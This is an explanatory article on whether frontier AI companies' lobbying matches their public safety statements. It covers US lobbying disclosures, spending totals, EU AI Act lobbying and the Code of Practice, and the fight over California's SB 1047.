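# Demanding that AI companies' lobbying match their stated safety positions

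## What the demand asks for and how corporate lobbying works

Lobbying alignment is agreement between what a company says publicly about policy and how it tries to influence policy, whether directly, through trade groups or by spending money. It is separate from AI alignment, the technical work of getting models to behave as their makers intend. Lobbying alignment became an issue in AI because several frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) have told the public that their technology could do catastrophic damage and that governments should regulate it. The same companies, their executives or groups they fund have also worked against particular rules. In response, campaigners, staff and investors have demanded that the companies' lobbying match their public statements.

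The demand has two parts. A company should publish its policy engagement, meaning all its attempts to influence rules through meetings, letters, testimony, advertising, trade groups and election money. It should also stop opposing rules of the kind it has endorsed. Each part is weak without the other, because a company could disclose its lobbying and still fight the rules it praises, and outsiders couldn't check a promise of consistency without disclosure.

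The demand does not oblige a company to back every bill that mentions AI safety. A developer that has called for testing powerful models before release can consistently oppose a bill that makes it liable for whatever its users do. Much of the argument therefore depends on how widely to read "of the kind". A very narrow reading covers only the exact measure a company once described, which no bill ever matches, while a very wide one treats any executive who has said "we welcome regulation" as having endorsed all regulation. The more workable approach is to identify what the company or its leaders have said governments should require of AI developers, then check whether the bill contains that requirement and whether the company tried to get it removed.

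### Four ways words and lobbying can part

The plainest contradiction is when a company calls for a requirement and then opposes, in its own name, a bill that contains it. Outsiders can document this easily because both statements are public. The company can also defend itself fairly easily, usually by saying that it objected to another of the bill's many provisions. The changes it asked legislators to make are therefore better evidence of whether its lobbying matches its stated position than its opposition alone.

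A company can also contradict its public position in private, for instance by praising a law in speeches while asking officials in writing to narrow it. Evidence of this tends to come from leaks or requests for official documents, so there are probably more cases than are publicly known, though no one knows how many.

Companies can also oppose a bill indirectly, through groups they fund. Trade associations, such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress in technology policy, are funded by member companies and lobby on their collective behalf. An association can write to a legislature against a bill without naming its members in the letter. A political committee that runs advertisements against a bill's sponsor gives its funders similar distance. Companies reply that an association has many members and no single one dictates its position. That is a fair point, but a member that disagrees can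 say so publicly or leave.

Silence is the hardest of the four to judge. A company may favour a rule and still do nothing while others lobby to defeat it before a vote. But no company can weigh in on every bill. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress. Silence looks like inconsistency only where the company's stated position was specific, the bill had a real chance of passing and the company had the means to help.

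### What the law makes visible

In the United States, the main federal record of lobbying comes from the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires quarterly reports from companies that employ lobbyists and from the lobbying firms they hire. Each report gives a dollar amount, rounded to the nearest $10,000 according to ProPublica, which runs a searchable database of the filings. It also lists the issues and bills, the chambers and agencies the lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names, but not which side the company took. Advertisements urging voters to call their senators mostly fall outside the Act, as do meetings with state legislators. Trade associations file under their own names, and their reports do not show which members wanted a given position. To connect a company to an association's lobbying, a researcher has to start from a membership list, if the association publishes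 one.

Companies that employ lobbyists in California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, report each quarter to the state's Secretary of State. These reports again list payments and bills but not the company's position. Before a legislative committee votes on a bill, its staff write an analysis that usually ends with the names of organisations that have registered support or opposition. This is one of the few official places where a company's position on an AI bill appears. However, the lists depend on letters to the committee, so they leave out what lobbyists say in private meetings. A company can also stay off the lists while an association it funds registers as an opponent.

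The European Union's Parliament, Council and Commission jointly run a Transparency Register. Companies on it estimate their yearly lobbying costs within a band, list the EU laws they are trying to influence and name the associations they belong to. Senior Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, including the date and a short subject line. The register has no field for what a company wanted. Companies do state their positions in replies to the Commission's public consultations, which the Commission generally publishes. Papers that companies hand over privately often stay unpublished until a journalist or campaign group files a request for access to documents.

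Election spending is reported separately, to the Federal Election Commission. The most familiar vehicle is the corporate political action committee, or PAC, which gives directly to candidates under tight limits. Anthropic registered one in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) describes its funding as voluntary gifts from employees, which federal law caps at $5,000 per person per year. A super PAC, by contrast, may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates, but it must name its donors. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards. A fair comparison requires deciding in advance whether an executive's personal gift counts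 as the company's own policy engagement, and applying the same rule to every company.

A dark-money group is a US organisation that spends on politics without having to name its donors. It can also give to a super PAC, whose filing then names the group but not its donors. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies and key individuals had given more than $180 million to dark-money groups and super PACs ahead of the 2026 midterms.

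Unlike lobbying reports, election filings show which side the spender took, because a super PAC must state whether each of its independent expenditures supports or opposes the candidate. But they don't show which policy the spending was meant to affect, and an advertisement against a legislator who wrote an AI bill need not mention AI. Linking the money to a policy takes further evidence, such as the super PAC's own account of its aims.

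### One lobbying report, line by line

Anthropic's federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June 2026 is a fair test of how much these forms reveal, because Anthropic filled it in at some length.

Line 13 gives the quarter's lobbying expenses as a single sum. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, put Anthropic's at $1.97 million. The form doesn't divide the sum by bill or subject, so a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic spent most of it on chip exports or on safety standards. Line 14 records the accounting method. A filer may use the Act's definition of lobbying or one of two tax-code definitions, which include some state lobbying and appeals to the public. The first-quarter report from Anthropic (2026) shows $1,560,000 under the Act's definition. A company using a tax-code definition would be counting a somewhat different set of activities.

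Line 15 sorts the work by general area, and Anthropic used seven codes, including those for the computer industry, defence, health care and energy. Line 16, "Specific lobbying issues", matters most for lobbying alignment. Anthropic listed 25 entries there under the computer industry code. Nine are broad subjects, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The other sixteen are more specific: an export-control rule, the annual defence authorisation bill, the federal budget and thirteen other bills.

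One of the thirteen is S.4656, the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026. The entry adds only "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence", which gives little more detail than the bill's title. Anthropic may have pressed senators to pass, amend or drop the bill. The form has no box for the position taken, and the law does not require one. The entry on legislation, regulations and standards is even vaguer. It could cover lobbying for or against preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, without mentioning it.

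Line 17 lists the House, the Senate, the White House Office and the Commerce and Treasury departments, but not which members or officials the lobbyists met, or when. Line 18 names seven lobbyists. The first-quarter report had listed three of them as new, along with their earlier government jobs; one had been a White House liaison to the Senate until January 2025. This information is useful for studying how people move between government and industry, but it does not show what Anthropic wanted. The form also has no place for the letters or draft amendments a company sent, or for what its trade associations argued in the same months.

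Other companies give less detail. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers $890,000 of spending in the last quarter of 2025, lists only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" on line 16 under the computer industry code. It names no bills, although the Act calls for bill numbers where practicable. A reader comparing the two forms will learn more about Anthropic's agenda than about OpenAI's, but nothing about either company's position. Leaving out positions can also hurt the companies, because a developer whose lobbyists asked for exactly the rules its chief executive had called for could not use the report to show it.

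### Spending totals and lobbyist counts

Most news coverage reports the amounts spent because the filings give them. The figures below for the second quarter of 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except Anthropic's, which is a more exact number from Quartz. The lobbying subjects are a selection from the same Axios article and from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), which covers the previous quarter.

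| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 | Some subjects in its 2026 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | Children's online safety, privacy, AI transparency, energy infrastructure |
| Google | $3.57 million | Children's online safety, copyright, chips, workforce training |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | Tax, digital trade, software patents, AI in education |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | Export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defence procurement |
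| OpenAI | $1.2 million | Copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity, privacy |

*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology firm. POGO put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million for the same quarter, 23% more than in the second. The newer companies account for much of the recent growth. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that in the first half of 2026 OpenAI nearly doubled its spending, to $2.22 million, and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, to $3.53 million. Google and Microsoft stayed close to their usual levels, at roughly $6.5 million and $5 million.

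These totals are a poor guide to a company's stance on AI rules, partly because so much of the money is spent lobbying on other issues. Microsoft's total includes work on tax and patents. Anthropic's includes defence procurement and export controls. In June 2026, Axios reported, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which led to its models becoming unavailable. A company in that position will lobby hard whatever it thinks about safety legislation.

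The totals on line 13 also don't distinguish money spent seeking a stricter standard from money spent opposing one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The same article notes that companies' stances vary and that some favour more oversight. Steinhauser may be right about the balance of the industry's money, especially with election spending included, but the amounts in lobbying reports cannot establish it.

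The sums are rough even as measures of effort. ProPublica warns that some organisations include spending that does not belong in the report, such as money for lobbying state governments. Adding reports together can also count the same money twice, because a company's own total already includes what it pays outside firms, and those firms file too. The federal figure also leaves out most of what a company might do through other channels. Amodei's single gift to a super PAC was more than four-fifths of what OpenAI spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter.

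Counting lobbyists does not solve these problems. Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, found that six companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026. Thirty of them worked at outside firms that represented two or more of the six, so it is hard to link them to any one company's position. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted more than 3,500 lobbyists on AI issues in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. It included anyone whose filings mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centers. That is a reasonable way to show how widespread AI has become in federal lobbying, but it includes people on every side. A lobbyist hired to work on "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced, general-purpose artificial intelligence", the subject of one engagement in ProPublica's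 database, would count the same as a lobbyist whom a developer had hired to defeat a safety bill.

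## The EU AI Act: public calls for rules and private requests to weaken them

The European Union's AI Act gave outsiders an early chance to compare what frontier developers said in public with what they had asked officials for. The law, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and places few requirements on most others. "High-risk" uses fall in between and include hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system meant for one of these uses needs a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before it can go on sale.

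That scheme suits a program built to screen job applications better than a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI's customers could use for almost any task involving text. The Commission's proposal left out such general-purpose models. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes minutes giving the Commission's initial reason: "only high-risk use is regulated". In 2022 France, then chairing the Council, where the EU's governments negotiate, proposed duties for the makers of general-purpose systems, though lighter than the full high-risk duties. In the Parliament, the Greens and the Left wanted any system without a fixed use to count as high-risk.

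The dispute was about who would have to meet the Act's strictest requirements. If a model itself counted as high-risk, its developer would have to meet them regardless of how customers used it. If the classification depended only on use, the responsibility would fall on the company that adapted the model for hiring or medicine.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to withdraw the licence. He then toured world capitals, calling for global regulation. On 20 June, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), an article in TIME, revealed that OpenAI had sent EU officials a seven-page paper the previous September asking them to narrow the AI Act. TIME published the paper in full.

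In it, OpenAI applauded the EU for attempting comprehensive legislation and accepted that AI needed oversight from outside the industry. It then asked for several specific changes, the most important of which concerned an exemption in the French text. A developer could avoid the new duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, but not if it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI wanted to delete that condition, arguing that it would reward developers for not looking for misuse. It proposed instead that developers be required to assess the possibility of misuse periodically and take reasonable measures against it. The criticism was a good one, but under OpenAI's wording a developer that knew of misuse could keep its exemption, and OpenAI did not specify who would judge whether the measures were reasonable.

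OpenAI also opposed a Parliament amendment that would have classified systems as high-risk if they generated text that could pass for a person's. The amendment would have covered GPT-3, but OpenAI argued that the Act's labelling rules were enough. Its other requests were narrower, and the final law met some more fully than others.

| OpenAI's request in 2022 | The Act as adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|
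| Exempt developers that exclude high-risk uses, check for misuse and act on it | No such exemption; general-purpose models are not high-risk in themselves, but their developers have separate duties |
| Rely on labelling instead of treating human-seeming output as high-risk | Labelling and disclosure rules, with no high-risk category for such output |
| Require no new assessment after changes that make a system safer | No general exemption for safety changes, though changes planned in the original assessment do not trigger a new one |
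| Limit the hiring and education categories to systems that materially affect people's opportunities | An exemption for many systems that do not materially influence decisions |
| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, and add new ones quickly | The Commission may do both, under set conditions |

Perrigo could not make this comparison in June 2023 because the "final text" in the TIME article was the Parliament's negotiating position. That text had dropped the amendment OpenAI disliked and created a separate, lighter set of duties for "foundation models". "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME. The 2024 law supports Chander's claim on the high-risk label, but it also created a stricter tier for the most capable models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith,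 Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes these models as a narrower group within the general-purpose category. Their developers must address dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, and OpenAI's paper had not asked for any such duty.

The match between OpenAI's request and the law does not show that OpenAI caused it. Google, Microsoft, several trade associations and the US government were making similar arguments about general-purpose AI in 2022, and some EU governments wanted to leave it out of the Act altogether.

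It is less clear than the headline suggests that OpenAI contradicted itself. The paper predated Altman's testimony by eight months and concerned much weaker models than those he wanted to license. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had requested its comments, that the draft had "evolved substantially" since, and that it supported the separate category for foundation models. But licensing and high-risk status both require developers to pass a check before they can bring a product to market. OpenAI proposed licensing as a general idea in Washington after resisting high-risk status in Brussels, where legislators were writing actual clauses. An unnamed Commission source also told TIME that OpenAI's staff had not explained "what good regulation should look like" at a meeting in June 2022. Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate".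 That slightly overstates it, since OpenAI did propose legal conditions for its exemption, but they closely resembled what the company said it was already doing.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in the Financial Times in 2020 that AI needed regulation. In July 2022 Google sent the Commission a paper saying that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that the rules on data, human oversight and transparency would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for these systems. Google also complained that the French proposal "completely shifts the burden" to the makers of general-purpose AI.

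However, Google had also stated this view publicly. In April 2022 its vice-president Marian Croak argued at a Google-sponsored Politico conference that general-purpose models should not have to meet the high-risk rules. Two MEPs working on the Act also took part. Google's lobbying therefore matched its specific public position, and Pichai's call for regulation was too general to contradict either. Microsoft was just as open, saying in a public letter to the Czech government, which chaired the Council after France, that it saw "no need" for a section of the Act on general-purpose AI.

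Some of the pressure came through associations. In September 2022 BSA, a software group that Microsoft founded in 1988, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject the general-purpose proposals. The head of the European Digital SME Alliance told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some of its small-business members to sign it. The alliance advised them not to, reasoning that if the developers of large models had no duties, the work of complying would fall on smaller firms that built products with those models. Allied for Startups did sign. Its sponsors include Google, Microsoft and Meta, but it says they have no vote and that it forms its positions with its startup members.

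The evidence on Meta is thinner. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Meta opposed strict obligations for general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023 and sought exemptions for open-source systems, which others can download and modify. Its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, publicly attacked the EU's approach. The final Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. Meta seems to have said much the same in public and in private, so it is a poor example of hypocrisy.

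The Institute found no public information about lobbying on the Act by Anthropic or xAI. This is weak evidence in their favour, because both companies were young (xAI was founded in 2023) and the lack of a published request does not show that a company made none or that it supported stricter rules.

The companies all reply that they supported the Act's aims and disputed only who should bear its duties. This is partly persuasive, because a developer cannot assess how a model will perform in a hospital it has never heard of. Microsoft argued that a tool without a known purpose could not comply with rules written around purposes. But a hospital cannot inspect the training data or fix a flaw in the model. The final Act accordingly divides the duties between those who build models and those who put them to high-risk uses. The reply is also more convincing from Google than from OpenAI, because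 the kind of licence Altman proposed would put the duty on the developer.

### How the requests became public

Most of this evidence comes from requests for access to EU documents. Through such requests, TIME obtained OpenAI's paper and the Commission's notes of two meetings with the company. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Google's paper, emails and minutes from the Commission, and Council papers through Sweden's office in Brussels. The group opposes corporate influence on principle, so its account of what the lobbying achieved warrants some caution, but the companies' own words do not depend on its interpretation.

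OpenAI's private requests considerably changed what was known about its position. Altman's speeches and testimony gave no hint of the amendments, and the EU's Transparency Register would at most have shown that the company was interested in the Act. The requests from Google and Microsoft mostly added detail to positions that were already public.

The public learned of OpenAI's amendments only after the Parliament and the Council had taken their positions, though the final negotiations between them were still to come. The Commission's registration stamp on OpenAI's paper is dated 11 May 2023, about eight months after OpenAI sent it. TIME published the paper six days after the Parliament voted on its position, and the Council had settled its own in December 2022.

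Much of the lobbying leaves no document to request. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings on AI that MEPs had recorded by mid-January 2023. Google had 28, more than anyone else, while Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of the meetings. Yet only the MEPs leading work on a law had to report their meetings, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. Their assistants, who do much of the drafting, and diplomats in the Council did not have to report theirs.

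### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code explaining how developers could meet them. Companies lobbied over the code too. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Fortune (2025) reported that in March, lawmakers who had helped shape the Act feared the Commission would weaken the rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration.

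The Commission published the final Code in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced. Signing is voluntary, but companies must meet the underlying duties whether or not they sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI.

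xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. "xAI supports AI safety," the company said in a statement that The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* carried. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. For a company whose stated concern is dangerous AI, that choice is at least coherent.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) reported. Meta had made the same objection confidentially months before. A score that measured only consistency would therefore rank Meta above a company that signed the Code after quietly getting it weakened.

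Signing is only modest evidence that a company supports strict rules. Companies also have good commercial reasons to sign, because the Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

### Requests to simplify and delay

By the time the Code appeared, parts of European industry wanted to postpone the Act itself. In his statement, quoted by TipRanks, Kaplan cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus and Siemens, asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". Mistral signed the Code, although it was one of the companies that sought a two-year delay, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

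The Commission declined at first, but in November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to loosen several digital laws, including the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) traces parts of the package to lobbying by large technology companies. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited Google, Meta and Microsoft to respond to the allegations, and none did.

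In a public policy paper from January 2026, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the Commission's steps to ease compliance timelines, called for "continued discipline around regulatory simplification" and noted that it had been the first US developer to sign the Code. In July, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorsed the Act's aim of helping people benefit from AI safely and asked for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, a description broad enough to fit almost any position on a particular clause.

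The Parliament approved the AI Act changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules were delayed to December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models went ahead on 2 August 2026. The delay therefore mostly helps companies that sell or use AI for purposes such as hiring, and a company can welcome it without contradicting its own call to license the most powerful models.

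The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and what they had changed in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk summarises urges the EU to build the capacity to check such answers, because the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

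## California's SB 1047: asking for regulation and opposing this bill

OpenAI had privately asked for changes to the EU AI Act. In California in 2024, several leading developers instead stated their views on a safety bill in signed letters, which anyone could compare with the bill and the companies' earlier promises.

State senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The state Senate approved it 32–1 in May, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, publicly supported the bill. The legislature passed an amended version at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

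### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing threshold. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

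The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included casualties or damage on that scale caused by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of similar gravity.

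Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm. It had to publish the protocol, leaving out trade secrets and anything dangerous to reveal, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit. It had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees who took safety concerns to state officials. Companies renting out large computing clusters had to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

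The Attorney General could sue a developer for up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. These penalties applied only if the violation had caused injury, death, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Even without harm, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to comply. The central duty was to take "reasonable care", which a court would judge partly by the quality of the developer's protocol and how it compared with those of similar companies.

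Earlier versions were stricter. In the spring, the bill required developers to make "a positive safety determination before initiating training", according to a coalition letter published by the software trade association SIIA (2024). In July it still required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and allowed large penalties even if nobody had been harmed. In August Wiener accepted amendments that weakened both provisions. Fortune (2024) reported that the amendments also replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and removed a planned new regulator. Some of that regulator's powers went to an existing state agency, and a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve the agency's rules on which models the law covered.

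### What the companies had already promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The table compares the bill with those commitments, as set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Duty in SB 1047 as passed | Closest promise made in Seoul |
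|---|---|
| Write and publish a safety protocol | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks |
| Test for critical harm before release | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot be kept below thresholds the company has set |
| Protect models against theft and misuse | Invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased models |
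| Make senior staff responsible for compliance | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Explain how outsiders are involved in checking, "if at all" |
| Report incidents within 72 hours | Work toward information sharing |
| Be able to shut the model down | None |
| Protect whistleblowers | None |
| Pay penalties and damages | None |

The Seoul commitments and SB 1047 overlap considerably on planning, testing and withholding dangerous models. The Seoul promise was stricter in one respect, because it covered developing a model as well as releasing it, while SB 1047 let a developer keep training and studying a model too dangerous to release. But the companies had promised almost nothing about outside enforcement. A company could therefore keep every Seoul commitment and still have a real disagreement with the bill, but only over who would check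 its conduct and what would happen if it failed to comply.

### What each company told legislators

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener dated 21 August, after the main amendments, and proposed no further changes. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely but that rules for them should come from the federal government. His main reasons were that federal agencies have the expertise to deal with weapons and other national security risks, and that a state law would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. That is nearly right, though Kwon did object to giving the Attorney General and the new board responsibility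 for weapons risks. He did not discuss the audits, the shutdown requirement or the whistleblower protections.

Two former OpenAI employees replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (Saunders and Kokotajlo, 2024). They accused Altman of calling for regulation and then opposing it "when actual regulation is on the table". They argued that developers had already "largely agreed" to the bill's requirements in Seoul and in earlier commitments to the White House. This is fair for the safety plans and testing, but not for the audits, penalties or whistleblower protections. Saunders and Kokotajlo particularly valued the whistleblower protections, writing that OpenAI had made departing staff sign away the right to criticise it or risk losing equity worth millions.

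OpenAI's preference for federal rules was not new, since Altman, its chief executive, had asked Congress for a federal licensing agency. But SB 1047 was a much weaker check than the licensing he had proposed, because a developer would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. OpenAI still opposed the bill, on the ground that the federal government should regulate instead of California.

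Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", which implies that it could have accepted some version of the bill but did not commit it to supporting one. It told lawmakers the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to Local News Matters. Meta registered "concerns", but its language was stronger than that label. In a five-page letter in June, its deputy chief privacy officer Rob Sherman objected to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was neutral but preferred a national law (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024).

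In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) took the position "support if amended". It endorsed what it called the "safety core": a published safety plan, honesty from the company about that plan, and an incentive to make it effective. It wanted the state to let the company decide what the plan contained, and to hold the company liable if a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe. The letter went through the bill section by section, and its main requests can be checked against the final text.

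| Anthropic's request in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but other state bodies took over some of its powers |
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophic risks | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, but court orders possible for any violation |
| Let the quality of a safety plan count in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
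| Drop uniform-pricing rules for computing power and AI models | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents | Not adopted; still 72 hours |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Not adopted |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Not adopted |

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had wanted. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the new version's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". Amodei set out pros and cons and never asked Newsom to sign. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that told the story from the supporters' side, therefore overstated Anthropic's support when it later counted the company among the bill's backers.

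Among the heads of frontier developers, Elon Musk of xAI backed the bill most clearly, endorsing it in a post on X. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* called the endorsement tepid, but it matched Musk's public warnings about AI, and the law would have applied to xAI too.

### Trade groups and investors

Opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a legislative tally that Pluribus News cites. Many of the opponents were business associations. One of them, TechNet, had OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta among its members, according to Lovely. Anthropic was therefore negotiating over the bill's text in its own name while belonging to a group that opposed the bill. Trackers of climate lobbying count such memberships in a company's score.

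The trade associations left less room for compromise than some of their members did. In a request for a veto, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies agreed that AI safety rules were "critical" but insisted that "there was no fixing this bill". A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024) credited the bill's supporters with amending it in good faith, but objected that it still "regulates model development instead of misuse". No amendment could have met that objection, which would also rule out the licences that Altman had requested. Todd O'Boyle (2024) of the Chamber of Progress, who had written to Wiener in the spring, opposed the bill but praised the plan for a public computing cluster, which placed no duties on developers. The group also derided the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies", although leading developers had just promised in Seoul to plan for severe risks.

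Venture capitalists ran the loudest campaign. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment, weaken the United States' lead and create arbitrary obstacles for a competitive industry. More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". These investors were not known for asking for AI regulation, so the charge of hypocrisy applies less to them than to the developers.

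### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) did not adopt OpenAI's main argument. In his veto message, he rejected the view that California has no role in regulating the national security implications of AI, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. He objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting.

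For similar reasons, EU officials had first designed the AI Act around how AI is used. But regulating uses does little to stop someone who wants to build a weapon and doesn't intend to obey the rules. Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that hardly anyone had opposed the bill for sparing small models. Industry critics had mostly complained that it would burden small companies. The blog's anonymous sources suspected that investors close to Newsom had swayed his decision, but they offered no direct evidence. The opponents got the veto they wanted, but that doesn't show that their arguments or lobbying caused it.

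### Good reasons to oppose the bill

It is reasonable to prefer federal rules, because the federal government has the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and fifty different state laws would be hard to follow. Wiener himself said he would have preferred "one strong federal law". But passing SB 1047 would not have stopped Congress from acting later, because the bill yielded to any federal law that preempted it. Anthropic told Newsom that Congress would probably not act in time. A company that says regulation should be federal should therefore be able to name a federal bill with comparable duties that it is trying to pass.

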